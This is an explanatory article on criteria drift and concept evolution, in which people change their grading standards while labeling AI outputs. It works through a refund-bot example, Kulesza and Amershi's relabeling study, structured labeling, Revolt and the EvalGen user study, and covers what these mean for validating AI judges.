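# Criteria drift and concept evolution when people grade AI outputs

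## How people's grades are used to check an AI judge

Criteria drift is a change in a grader's criteria, or in how the grader interprets them, caused by grading itself. Researchers named it in 2024 after watching people assess the outputs of large language models. The graders changed their idea of a good answer because they noticed things in the answers that they had not thought of before. Concept evolution, an older term from machine learning, describes much the same change in people who sort examples into categories.

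Criteria drift matters in practice because teams use a few human grades to check a large number of automatic ones. A busy chatbot produces more replies than any team can read, so teams use an AI judge, which is a language model prompted to grade another model's outputs. To decide whether to trust the judge, they compare its grades with a person's on a sample of replies. If the person's standard changed partway through the sample, it is unclear which standard the judge's grades match.

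### Ten replies from a support bot

Suppose an online shop runs a bot that answers emails about refunds, and the head of support wants an AI judge to grade its replies. She starts with three criteria: a reply must state the refund policy correctly, answer the customer's question, and stay polite. A reply that fails any of them is bad. She then reads ten replies in order and labels each one good or bad. Partway through, she adds a fourth criterion, that a reply must not ask for information the customer has already given.

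Once the labels are done, she writes the judge prompt, the instructions that the AI judge will follow. In it, she lists her four criteria and asks for a one-word verdict. She then runs the judge on the same ten replies.

| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her label | good | good | bad | good | bad | good | bad | good | bad | good |
| Judge's verdict | good | bad | bad | good | bad | good | bad | good | bad | good |

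They match on nine replies out of ten, so the judge's agreement is 90%. That number can be misleading on its own. Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Build an expert judge* gives the example of a dataset in which 90% of the items deserve a pass. A judge that passes everything scores 90% on it but never catches a bad output. So teams also report how the judge does on good and bad items separately. Here it flags all four replies she called bad (a true positive rate, or recall, of 100%) and passes five of the six she called good (a true negative rate of 83%).

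Another common figure, Cohen's kappa, discounts agreement that luck alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both graders gave verdicts at random, each at their own usual rate. She calls 40% of replies bad and the judge calls 50% bad, so p_e = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, and κ = (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The Chrome guide sets a minimum of 0.61 between human experts before a team builds the judge, so 0.8 would satisfy most people.

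Real teams follow the same steps with more data. Chrome for Developers has experts agree on a strict rubric, or list of criteria, before they label anything. They then label 30 to 50 samples and write down a reason for each verdict. With three or more experts, the majority verdict on each sample becomes the ground truth, meaning the label treated as correct. The judge prompt uses the experts' exact rubric. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar's *AI Evals*, a long FAQ for engineers, recommends 100 to 200 labeled examples per type of failure. A small share may appear in the judge prompt as examples, 40 to 45% are used to tune it, and the rest are held back for one final test. The shop skipped that last precaution, since the head of support tests the judge on the same replies that gave her the fourth criterion. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which works through a frustrated customer's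 refund request much like the shop's, also recommends calibrating AI judges against human graders. The human-labeled outputs used for this are called the validation set.

### A standard that stays put

This way of checking a judge assumes that the labels reflect a standard the grader had before she started and still has when she finishes. Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017) wrote in *A New Paradigm for Building Machine Learning Systems* that traditional machine learning "assumes that the target concept is fixed and is defined by the labels". The judge's 90% score depends on the same assumption.

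It is easy to see in the notation of Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, who treat labeling as a kind of measurement. Their basic model is

Y_ijt = μ_j + ε_ijt

where Y_ijt is the label that person i gives item j on occasion t, μ_j is the item's true label, and ε_ijt is error. The error has three parts: the difficulty of the item, the stable habits of the person, and passing circumstances such as tiredness. Only the error carries the index t. The true label has no date on it. A second version of the model lets the true label differ from person to person, which suits subjective tasks like spotting hate speech, but a difference between people is still a different thing from one person changing her mind.

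In the shop, the head of support changed her criteria at reply seven. The customer had already given her order number twice, and the bot asked for it again, though it was polite and stated the policy correctly. The reply met all three criteria, but the head of support thought it was terrible, so she labeled it bad and wrote a fourth criterion to say why. She read replies eight to ten with all four criteria in mind, and reply nine failed the new one.

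She graded replies one to six on only three criteria. Her bad labels, on replies three and five, are safe because an extra requirement cannot make a failed reply pass. Her four good labels show only that those replies met the criteria she had at the time. A grader who is not looking for repeated questions has no reason to note one, so she cannot tell from the labels which of the four replies, if any, still deserve to be called good.

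So she rereads them, and finds that reply two also asks for an order number the customer had already given in the subject line. Reply two is the only case on which she and the judge disagreed, and her report counted it as the judge's false alarm. By her present standard the judge was right and her label is out of date. With more labels like that, the agreement figure could be too high or too low. Which labels are in doubt depends on how her standard changed. If reply seven had instead loosened it, by convincing her that a brusque but quick answer is polite enough, only the earlier bad labels would be in doubt.

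Rereading six replies takes a couple of minutes, but rereading two hundred takes much longer and can be expensive if outside experts supplied the labels. Simard and colleagues call relabeling a huge burden on the person who has to do it. Husain and Shankar warn readers not to underestimate criteria drift, and tell teams that revise a rubric after a disagreement to relabel the affected examples. Chrome for Developers suggests that a lone expert relabel a random 10% of the data a week later without seeing the old labels, and takes poor agreement as a sign of an unstable rubric. That check can show that the expert's grading has changed, but it doesn't update the other 90% of the labels.

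### Criteria drift and concept evolution

Concept evolution is an older idea than criteria drift. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) defines it as change in a labeler's abstract notion of the target category, such as spam email or web pages about travel. This change makes labels inconsistent. Simard and colleagues give the example of someone collecting web pages about gardening who first includes the pages of botanical gardens and later decides they don't belong. Her early labels then contradict her later ones, although each reflected what she thought at the time.

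Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues coined "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after watching nine developers grade a language model's outputs with a tool called EvalGen. They describe two forms. A grader may add a criterion after seeing a new type of bad output, as the head of support did, or she may keep a criterion's wording but interpret it differently. The second form often amounts to changing her acceptance threshold, the minimum quality she accepts in an output.

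Criteria drift and concept evolution overlap a good deal. If "acceptable reply" is a category, then criteria drift is concept evolution within that category, and the criteria are its definition written out in parts. The two differ mostly in the task. People who label web pages decide what each page is, often with no written definition, while people who grade outputs decide whether each one is good enough, usually against several stated requirements. The outputs also come from a system that the graders' team keeps changing. Shankar and colleagues point out that any change to that system can start a new round of drift, since the criteria depend on the faults that graders see. For example, a better bot might never ask twice for an order number, and graders would write different rules based on its other faults.

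### Other reasons for a mismatch

Labels can conflict with each other, or with a judge's verdicts, even when nobody's standard has changed. The most common cause is a simple mistake. Chew and colleagues give the example of a person who watches three hours of television a day but reports two hours in one survey and four in the next, because memory and attention vary. Similarly, if tiredness leads the head of support to pass a reply that quotes the wrong refund deadline, she has misapplied a criterion she already held, and would say so as soon as someone pointed it out. When she labeled reply two, she had not yet formed the criterion it breaks. She would now reverse both labels, so telling the two cases apart requires knowing her reason or seeing a pattern across many labels.

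Disagreement between people is also easy to mistake for drift. A colleague might have thought all along that asking for the order number again is a sensible security check. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on variation in human labels, separates genuine differences like this from errors such as sloppiness or misread instructions. It cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between AI responses, in which more than 30% of the examples contained disagreement and fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure error. A team can measure disagreement by comparing two people's grades at one time, but to find drift it has to compare one person's grades at two times. Strong agreement between people does not guarantee that each person's grading has stayed the same. If three graders discuss reply seven and all adopt the fourth criterion, they may agree perfectly from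 then on, even though all three have changed their standards. Anthropic's test of a well-written task, that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, has the same limit.

The term "concept drift" causes trouble of its own, because it sounds like a synonym and is not one. In machine learning it refers to data that change over time. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, defines it as a change in the joint probability of inputs X and labels y, which factors into two parts:

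P_t(X, y) = P_t(X) × P_t(y | X)

When only P(X) changes, the cases are different, but each would get the same label as before. Researchers call this covariate shift or virtual drift. *CaDrift* (2026), a paper on generating artificial data of this kind, gives the example of pictures of cars in fog instead of sunshine, which are new inputs even though the concept of a car hasn't changed. For the shop, an example would be a January in which most emails come from people returning gifts. When P(y | X) changes, the same case gets a different label, which is called real concept drift. A grader who changes her mind fits that definition, but it doesn't specify a cause, whereas criteria drift and concept evolution both attribute the change to a person having seen more examples. A change in the cases can also lead to a change in the labels, since the gift returns may include a kind of bad reply that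 the head of support has never seen.

An AI judge that nobody has altered can stop matching the intended human policy just because the cases it receives have changed. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) call this judge drift in *PromptOps*. They tested repairs on streams of 500 turns from online-shopping conversations, using the average of three people's scores as the reference for each turn. Those scores came from an existing dataset and stayed fixed, so the experiment covers changes in the mix of cases but not graders who revise their standard.

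Finally, the team or its supplier may replace the model behind the judge. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, used the same judge prompt and the same pool of machine learning research proposals, and replaced only the model with its successor in three model families. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 looked stricter than Gemma 3 on a set of specially chosen proposals, but on the wider pool the difference was too small to be sure of. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score, and 59% of the top-30% selection changed. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, also found that a score can change when the responses don't, and that newer or larger judges are not reliably better. If the shop's agreement fell from nine replies to six the morning after such a swap, with the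 same ten replies and the same labels, the drop could not come from a change in the head of support's standard. She could confirm this by running the old model on those replies, if the supplier still offers it.

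## Machine learning experts who labeled the same web pages twice

The head of support found one outdated label when she reread six replies. Kulesza and colleagues looked for the same kind of change on a larger scale by having nine machine learning experts label 200 web pages, then label them again four weeks later. On average, an expert gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points between experts, according to *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (2016), a talk by the study's co-author Amershi.

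On 200 pages, that is about 37 changed labels per person. An expert one standard deviation more consistent than average changed 23, and an expert one standard deviation less consistent changed 50. An AI judge that exactly matched an average expert's second-session labels would agree with only about 82% of that expert's first-session labels.

Random mistakes alone could produce this much inconsistency. Suppose an expert's idea of the category never changed, but in each session she gave any page the wrong label with probability e. Her two labels differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). Setting that equal to 0.183, the average share of changed labels, gives e ≈ 0.10. So an expert who mislabeled about one page in ten at random in each session would be as inconsistent as the average expert in the study. That error rate is high, but some web pages are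 hard to categorize, and people also contradict themselves when they repeat ratings in many other tasks. The share of changed labels therefore doesn't show whether any expert's concept changed.

### Which way the labels changed

Kulesza and colleagues therefore also checked the direction of the changes, using a chi-square test of symmetry. Suppose one expert was sorting pages into gardening and not gardening, with these results (the numbers are invented, but close to the study's average consistency):

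| | Second session: gardening | Second session: not gardening |
|---|---|---|
| **First session: gardening** | 70 | 26 |
| **First session: not gardening** | 11 | 93 |

She kept her label on 70 + 93 = 163 pages, and the test ignores those. Of the 37 pages she changed, 26 left the gardening category and 11 joined it. If b and c are the two kinds of change, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (26 − 11)² / (26 + 11) = 225 / 37 ≈ 6.1

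If changes in both directions were equally likely, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and reach 6.1 between 1% and 2% of the time, so the change in her labels is statistically significant. If 19 pages had changed in one direction and 18 in the other, her consistency would have been the same, but the statistic would have been 0.03. With 37 changes, the split has to be at least 25 to 12 to be significant.

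Random slips should change her labels from yes to no as often as from no to yes. Let p be the probability that she calls a page gardening on a given occasion. The chance that she says yes and then no is p(1 − p), the same as the chance that she says no and then yes. This is true of both obvious and borderline pages, even if she makes one kind of mistake more often than the other. Someone who overlooks a fifth of the real gardening pages, but almost never lets in a wrong one, will have too few gardening labels in both sessions, but her changes will still balance. If she comes to think that botanical gardens don't belong, however, p falls for all of those pages between the two sessions, and more of her labels will change from yes to no than from no to yes.

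Six of the nine experts showed a statistically significant change in their labels between the two sessions. If all nine had only made random slips, a test at the usual 5% level would wrongly flag about one person in twenty, and it would flag six or more of the nine in roughly one study in a million. So most of these experts labeled the pages in a systematically different way in the second session.

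One-sided changes in an expert's labels don't prove that her concept changed. An expert who was more tired the second time, and clicked "no" whenever a page took too long to read, would also produce them. The test also misses some real changes. If an expert removes 15 pages about botanical gardens from the category and adds 15 about houseplants, she has changed her mind about both, but the changes balance and the statistic is zero. Something similar may have happened with some of the other three experts. The result for six of the nine experts is good evidence that labels often shift, but the number who revised their concept may be higher or lower.

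The test also doesn't show when the shift happened, which matters because concept evolution is supposed to come from seeing examples. Suppose the expert settled on how to label botanical gardens around page 80 of the first session. Her labels from then on would match the second session, apart from slips, and most of the one-sided changes would be among the first 80 pages. If she had instead come back four weeks later with a different idea of gardening, those changes would be spread over all 200 pages. Anyone who records the order in which a person labels the items can check this.

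The symmetry test needs a fair number of changed labels, which recent studies don't always have. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) is a study of antithesis ("X rather than Y") in papers on language technology. Two annotators judged, among other things, whether examples were annoying, and each saw 80 items a second time without being told. The first kept the same label on 61 of the 80 and the second on 67. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, while the second changed two to "annoying" and none away. An exact version of the symmetry test, suited to small counts, gives p = 1 for the first annotator and p = 0.5 for the second.

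Neither result shows drift, but the second test could hardly have detected it, because with only two changes the lowest possible p-value is 0.5. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six changes, all in the same direction. The 2014 study had many more, about 37 per person. The second annotator called 5.6% of the examples from 2026 preprints annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labeled on a different day. The items came in random order, so a lower tolerance on the second day is a plausible explanation. The rate stayed flat within each batch, which looks more like a new acceptance threshold on the second day than gradual learning from examples.

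### Structured labeling

Ordinary labeling software makes it hard for people to deal with a change of mind. It shows an item and files it under yes or no, depending on whether the person says it belongs to the category. In Amershi's example, the category is "cat", and after seven pictures the screen shows four cats and three non-cats. Someone deciding how to label a lion can't see whether she has already labeled one, or how.

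Researchers on interactive machine learning, in which a person trains a model by giving it examples and watching the results, had mostly assumed that the person's job was to answer "what class is this object?" In an earlier study, *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2010) let people compare several possible models during training. People readily revised their work when the software allowed it. The study was about revising models rather than categories, but it suggested that a tool that only collects answers leaves out part of what people do.

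As a solution, Kulesza and colleagues proposed structured labeling, which keeps the yes and no categories and adds one for undecided items. Within each category, people can create their own groups and tag them. For example, an expert labeling the gardening pages might put a page about growing tomatoes under yes, then come to one that gives a botanical garden's opening hours. She isn't sure about it, so she files it under yes for now, in a new group tagged "botanical gardens". When she finds a similar page forty pages later, she sees the tag, remembers her decision, and adds the page to the group.

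After a few more pages, she concludes that these pages are really about tourism, so she moves the group to no, which changes the label of every page in it at once. Later she notices that some of them give planting advice from the garden's staff, so she splits the group and moves those pages back to yes. If she has also made a group called "parks" and no longer sees why it should be separate, she can merge the two.

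The team also built an assisted version, which recommends a group for each new item and shows similar items to help with the decision. A patent on the tool, *Structured labeling to facilitate concept evolution in machine learning*, lists several ways to measure similarity, either between two items or between an item and a group. Two of them, term frequency–inverse document frequency and cosine similarity, usually go together. The first gives each word on a page a weight:

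weight = (times the word appears on the page) × ln(number of pages / number of pages with the word)

Common words therefore count for little. If 100 of the 200 pages contain "garden", each use of it is worth ln 2 ≈ 0.7. If only ten contain "admission", each use is worth ln 20 ≈ 3.0. Cosine similarity then compares two lists of weights, a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity score is 1 when two pages use the weighted words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. For example, suppose a new page has "garden" five times and "admission" twice, ignoring all other words. It scores 0.97 against a botanical garden's page that has "garden" four times and "admission" three times. It scores 0.27 against a page on growing vegetables that has "garden" six times and "soil" four times ("soil" is on 40 of the 200 pages). The software would therefore suggest the botanical gardens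 group. The patent also covers automatic descriptions of a group, which the software builds from search terms associated with the group's items.

Kulesza and colleagues studied concept evolution and their two designs in five experiments, including a controlled lab study. People revised their labels significantly more with structured labeling than with traditional labeling. They also labeled more consistently and preferred the new tool. Amershi gives chi-square results for the number of revisions, the number of groups and the consistency of the labels. Each has two degrees of freedom, which fits a comparison of the traditional, structured and assisted tools, and all three p-values are below 0.04. These results show that the tools differed but not by how much. Making and naming groups takes time, so a small gain in consistency might not be worth it.

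People revised more and were also more consistent. Both can be true because a revision made during labeling brings early labels into line with what the person thinks now. The consistency figure for the nine experts compares labels from two sessions, so every change between them lowers it. The expert who moves her botanical gardens to "no" is doing the same thing as the head of support who reread her first six replies, but she has less to read.

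The assisted version calls for caution, though, because software that recommends groups by shared words will push similar-looking pages toward the same label, making labels more consistent whether or not they are right. The page with planting advice and the page with ticket prices both mention the botanical garden many times, so an expert who accepts the suggestion without reading closely will consistently group them together.

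A team can also measure a model's accuracy on each group separately, as Amershi mentions. For an AI judge, that would show whether its errors are scattered or fall mostly in one kind of case.

### Revolt

In structured labeling, the person who labels also decides what the category means. Many datasets instead come from crowd workers, who label items online for small payments, following someone else's guidelines. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, argue that complete guidelines are often too much work to write, even for concepts that seem simple. When the guidelines leave a case open, workers interpret it differently and their labels conflict. Requesters, the people who commission the labels, usually respond by screening workers or looking for poor work. Neither helps here because the workers have done nothing wrong, and requesters may reject honest work.

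Revolt, the system Chang and colleagues built, uses the disagreements instead. Workers first vote on whether each item belongs to the category. If they agree, the item gets that label. If they don't, they explain their votes, read each other's explanations, and sort the disputed items into categories they create. The requester reviews these categories afterwards and decides which ones to include, so she doesn't have to foresee the hard cases.

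Suppose the workers agree on 150 of the 200 gardening pages and sort the other 50 into six groups, one of which holds 14 pages from botanical gardens. The requester now has six decisions to make instead of 50. If she includes the botanical gardens and regrets it a month later, she can change all 14 labels at once without going back to the workers. This works only if the groups follow the distinctions she cares about. If she wants only the pages with planting advice, and the workers have grouped them with pages that list ticket prices, somebody has to open all 14.

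Chang and colleagues compared Revolt with traditional crowd labeling, in which the requester supplies the guidelines. Revolt produced high-quality labels without guidelines, but it cost more. They also tried a version without collaboration, which was less accurate and more expensive. So reading each other's reasons seems to help workers label, and the gain did not come only from paying for more opinions.

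Whether Revolt is worth the higher price depends on how often the requester changes her mind. Chang and colleagues point out that she can reuse the groups for different boundaries without collecting new data. Suppose Revolt costs three times as much as one ordinary round of labeling (an invented figure), and every new set of guidelines requires another ordinary round. After two changes of mind, the two methods have cost the same, and after a third, Revolt is cheaper. If she never changes her mind, she has paid triple, mostly to avoid writing guidelines. This comparison is a little unfair to the ordinary method, since a careful requester might pay for new labels only on the items that the change affects, but she can't identify those items from plain yes-or-no labels.

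### Applying a change of mind to earlier labels

Structured labeling and Revolt both keep some of the reasons behind a label. To update a bare "yes" on a botanical garden's page, a labeler has to reread the page. If the page also has a tag or belongs to a group, she can update it and all the others like it with one decision, which lets her change her mind late without throwing away her early work.

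Later systems also let the set of categories change. *The Exploratory Labeling Assistant*, by Felix and Dasgupta, describes software for analysts who have many documents and don't yet know what categories they will need. Park and colleagues (2024) built DynamicLabels, in which crowd workers apply a draft set of labels and suggest new ones, and the person who wrote the draft uses their feedback to revise it. Sixteen people tried it in a study with two datasets. The workers' suggestions helped participants see weaknesses in their own labels and other ways to divide the data, and the tool made their revisions more structured and flexible. The study is evidence about how people revise labels, so a team would still need to check whether the resulting labels are better.

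These tools all work best when the labeler, or somebody in the crowd, notices that a case is doubtful. The head of support's second reply didn't look doubtful, so in structured labeling she would have filed it with the clear passes, with no tag about the order number. In Revolt, workers checking her three original criteria would probably all have voted to pass it, and nobody would have written an explanation. A group helps when a labeler changes her mind about a kind of case she had already set apart. It helps much less when she adds a criterion for a fault she had never looked for, as some developers in the EvalGen study did, and someone or something then has to go back through the early items.

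Software can sometimes do part of that work. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) describes a method for updating old records after a definition changes. It finds the records that the change could affect and automatically relabels those whose new label a program can work out with certainty. People label only a selection of the rest. The method prioritizes records whose new label is hard to infer, and records that are typical of many others, so that people don't spend time on near-duplicates.

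For the shop, a program could search for replies in which the bot asks for an order number that already appears in the customer's email, and change those labels to bad. Replies that ask the customer to "describe the problem" are harder, because someone has to judge whether the first email already described it well enough. The program would catch reply two, as long as it searched subject lines too.

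## EvalGen: developers who changed their criteria while grading

A program that searches the shop's replies for repeated requests for an order number is a small automatic check. A team usually needs several such checks, some written in code and some as judge prompts, and must test whether they agree with a person's grades. Shankar and colleagues built EvalGen to help developers write these checks and test them. Their evidence for criteria drift is what developers said and did while using the tool.

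### How EvalGen chooses a check

EvalGen is an extension of ChainForge, an open-source program for testing prompts. A developer starts with a prompt and a batch of outputs that a language model produced from it. GPT-4 uses the prompt to suggest criteria in plain language, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. She also chooses whether code or a language model should check each criterion. She can instead write the criteria herself, or grade at least five outputs before seeing any suggestions.

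GPT-4 then writes one or more candidate checks for each criterion. Each check is a Python function or a judge prompt that passes or fails every output. For the shop's fourth criterion, one candidate might be a function that looks for the words "order number" in the reply and a long string of digits in the customer's email. Another might be a judge prompt that checks whether the bot requests anything the customer already supplied.

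While EvalGen writes and runs the candidates, the developer grades outputs with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. She can explain what is wrong with a bad output and change earlier grades. To stop grading, she clicks a button labeled "I'm Tired". For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that agrees best with her grades, leaving out any that fail too many of the outputs she liked. It then shows her a report card on how well the chosen checks agree with her grades, and she can run those checks on the whole batch.

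Developers give each output a single thumbs up or thumbs down, because grading each criterion separately would take longer. EvalGen treats a thumbs up as meaning that the output meets every criterion, so it lowers the ranking of any check that fails that output. A thumbs down is less informative because the output may have failed any of the criteria.

EvalGen also chooses which outputs the developer grades. It scores each output by adding up the pass rates of the checks it fails. Failing a check that passes 95% of outputs adds 0.95, while failing one that passes only 10% adds 0.10, because failing a check that nearly everything fails is weak evidence that an output is bad. EvalGen then alternates between high-scoring outputs, which are probably bad, and low-scoring ones. When Shankar and colleagues tested this with 16 graded outputs at a time, random sampling gave much less predictable results.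 Alternating probably also shows a developer more faults in ten minutes than random sampling would, which could lead her to revise her criteria sooner.

### Coverage, false failure rate and alignment

EvalGen ranks checks by two figures. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the checks catch, and the false failure rate (FFR) is the share of good outputs that they wrongly fail:

coverage = (bad outputs that at least one check fails) / (all bad outputs)

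FFR = (good outputs that at least one check fails) / (all good outputs)

The developer's grades decide which outputs count as bad or good. Coverage is the same thing as the true positive rate in the refund example, and one minus the FFR is the true negative rate. Alignment is the harmonic mean of those two:

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + (1 − FFR))

A harmonic mean is low whenever either number is low. A judge that passes everything has a coverage of 0 and therefore an alignment of 0. A judge that fails everything also has an alignment of 0, because its FFR is 1.

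Before the user study, the researchers tried the selection method on two datasets. In one of them, GPT-3.5-Turbo had written descriptions of 100 Amazon products, and two of the researchers graded them all and called 49 bad. EvalGen's four checks had a coverage of 0.73 and an FFR of 0.39, so

alignment = 2 × 0.73 × 0.61 / (0.73 + 0.61) = 0.8906 / 1.34 ≈ 0.6646

or 66.46%. In numbers of descriptions, the checks caught about 36 of the 49 bad ones and wrongly failed about 20 of the 51 good ones. More than a third of the descriptions they failed were therefore good. Shankar and colleagues call alignment an F1 score, but the usual F1 score combines coverage with precision, the share of failed outputs that really are bad. Here that would come to about 69%, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

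The researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that writes criteria and checks without human input. On the product descriptions, SPADE chose nine checks with the same FFR as EvalGen's but a coverage of only 0.49, for an alignment of 54.35%. One of its checks searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", although a description can easily be negative without them. The other dataset had 84 medical conversation summaries, which were not supposed to contain personal details. EvalGen chose three checks for this dataset and SPADE chose five, but both had an alignment of 48.29% and caught only a third of the bad outputs.

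EvalGen used only 16 grades per dataset while SPADE used all of them, so asking a person for criteria seems to help. But the researchers supplied the criteria, and two of the researchers graded every output. The test therefore shows how well EvalGen works for someone who already knows what they want, whereas the developers in the user study often didn't know.

### Nine developers and 100 tweets

The researchers recruited participants by posting on Twitter for people interested in "who validates the validators". They took the first nine who had experience building software with language models for a company or product. The group included software engineers, machine learning scientists, startup executives and independent consultants.

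The task was named entity recognition, picking out the people, companies and other named things in a text. GPT-3.5-Turbo had processed 100 tweets with a prompt that asked for up to three well-known entities from each tweet, in a bulleted list with a one-sentence description of each. The prompt also told the model not to extract hashtags as entities. Participants could change the prompt, and three did, including one who switched the task to sentiment analysis.

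Each developer used EvalGen over Zoom for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud, then had a ten-minute interview. Six asked for suggested criteria straight away, and one wrote a criterion before asking. The other two, P4 and P9, graded five to ten outputs first. Later, while GPT-4 was writing the checks, some people graded for up to ten minutes and others stopped after ten grades.

Eight of the nine developers were pleasantly surprised by the suggested criteria, and P4 said they helped with writer's block. Some still wished they had looked at more outputs first. According to an earlier version of Shankar and colleagues' paper, P2 thought the tool should make everyone read at least 20. P9 chose to grade first only because it seemed to take the least thought but, while grading, found rules that were not in the prompt. P9 later changed the criteria again.

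### New criteria and new readings of old ones

Five of the nine developers (P2, P5, P6, P8 and P9) wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Shankar and colleagues count both as criteria drift, but the two affect earlier grades differently. A new criterion casts doubt only on earlier thumbs up, as in the shop, while reinterpreting an old one can make the standard stricter or looser, so it can cast doubt on earlier thumbs down too.

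P2 and P8 loosened their criterion that the extracted entities should be proper nouns. At first they gave a thumbs down to any output with an entity that wasn't one. After seeing that the number of proper nouns varied from output to output, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. An output with the entities "Nike", "Serena Williams" and "sneakers" would fail under the first standard but pass under the second, so P2 and P8 would need to recheck their early thumbs-down grades. If the criterion in the judge prompt is just "entities are proper nouns", a colleague comparing the prompts from before and after the change would see no difference.

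The researchers write that participants reinterpreted criteria "to better fit the LLM's behavior". P2 and P8 may have realized that one common noun among three entities does little harm, and that they had never really wanted "all". Or they may have got used to a model that often made this mistake and lowered their acceptance threshold. The grades would look the same either way, though a team would welcome the first change and worry about the second.

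The rule about hashtags was ambiguous from the start. P7 noticed that some outputs copied hashtags such as #justdoit from the tweets, while others named only the entity, such as "Nike" for #Nike. P7 began to wonder whether an entity from a hashtag was acceptable without the symbol, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." P5 was also unsure.

P5 decided that "Nike" should not appear at all if it came from a hashtag, whereas P9 wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave them both the same check, code that searched for the # character, which matched P9's grades but not P5's. More grading would not have helped P5, because all the candidate checks GPT-4 had written misread the criterion in much the same way.

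Shankar and colleagues suggest that this was partly criteria drift, since P5 refined the criterion only after grading several outputs. Two people also disagreed, and GPT-4 misinterpreted what P5 meant, but only P5's refinement was a change over time. In a similar case, one participant preferred "Nike" as the entity and another was satisfied with "Nike Shoes", but neither seems to have changed their mind. Some grades were probably also wrong. Five developers didn't trust their own grades on criteria such as word count, which people can only guess without a program to measure it exactly.

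P8 twice graded an output as bad, without thinking it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Anyone who looked only at P8's labels would think P8's criteria had stayed the same, so labels can hide drift as well as exaggerate it. EvalGen would also choose checks that fit an opinion P8 no longer held. People who used structured labeling became more consistent by updating their old labels, whereas P8 made new labels match the old ones. Shankar and colleagues report that several participants did go back and change earlier grades, and were glad they could.

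Out-of-date grades can lead EvalGen to keep the wrong check. Suppose the head of support uses it for her fourth criterion, with her original ten labels, and that replies three and five had failed for other reasons. A check that finds every repeated question flags replies two, seven and nine. It catches two of the four replies she called bad, but it also fails reply two, one of the six she called good. Its alignment is

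2 × 0.5 × 0.833 / (0.5 + 0.833) ≈ 0.625

A worse check, which ignores subject lines, misses reply two. It also catches two of the four bad replies, but it has no false failures:

2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.667

EvalGen would keep the worse check. If she first corrects the label on reply two, the better check catches three of the five bad replies and scores 0.75, while the worse one catches two and scores 0.57.

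### How well the developers thought the checks matched

At the end, the developers rated their agreement with the statement "I felt like the assertions aligned with my grades" from 1 to 7, where 7 is best. "Assertions" is the researchers' word for checks.

| Rating | Developers who gave it |
|---|---|
| 6 | P1 |
| 5 | P2, P5 and P9 |
| 4 | P4 |
| 3 | P3 and P6 |
| 2 | P8 |
| 1 | P7 |

Four people were above the midpoint and four below. In the earlier version of the paper, Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to developers' uncertainty about their own criteria. The published version leaves this explanation out. The ratings give it little support, since the five people who both added and reinterpreted criteria averaged 4.0 and the other four averaged 3.5.

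Four developers (P3, P5, P7 and P9) had another reason to be dissatisfied. They were confused because their grades seemed to have little effect on some of the checks that EvalGen chose. P7 gave the lowest rating of all. Nine ratings are too few to tell how much each reason mattered.

### The argument that criteria may never settle

Shankar and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion than that five developers changed their minds. Their argument goes roughly like this:

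1. To grade outputs, a person needs criteria.
2. Grading outputs helps the person work out what the criteria are.
3. So nobody can completely determine the criteria before grading.
4. The criteria that people arrive at depend on the particular outputs they have seen.
5. New outputs keep coming, and they change whenever somebody edits the prompt or replaces the model.
6. So the criteria may never settle, however long people spend grading.

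The researchers call the first two steps a catch-22, but in practice developers can get around it by starting with rough criteria, grading a few outputs and then revising the criteria. The catch-22 is a bigger problem for methods that need settled criteria and expert labels before they begin. The researchers give the example of AutoCalibrate, which uses a large set of expert labels to fit an AI judge to human preferences.

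The third step is more convincing for some criteria than for others. The developers could tell in advance that an output should be a bulleted list of no more than three entities, because the prompt said so, and none of the researchers' examples of drift involves either rule. It is harder to foresee every way a description of an entity might be bad. Five of the nine developers revised their criteria, which shows that developers often don't know beforehand everything they will want. It doesn't show that they can't know, although that claim is plausible for open-ended outputs.

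Shankar and colleagues anticipate the objection that the developers ran out of time and might have settled on their criteria after an hour or two. They answer that the developers were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, so more time would bring more outputs and more adaptation. This argument is speculative, and it works only if the new outputs keep differing from the old ones in ways that matter.

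As long as nobody changes the system, a developer should need new criteria less often as she grades more outputs, though she may never stop needing them entirely. If a fault occurs in 5% of outputs, the chance that she hasn't seen it is about 60% after ten outputs (0.95¹⁰) and 0.6% after 100. For a fault that occurs in 1% of outputs, the chances are 90% and 37%. A developer who stops after ten outputs has probably missed several faults that she would want a criterion for, while one who reads several hundred has missed only rare ones. Reinterpretation of existing criteria doesn't have to slow down in the same way, because a person can keep wavering over a type of borderline case that she has seen fifty times.

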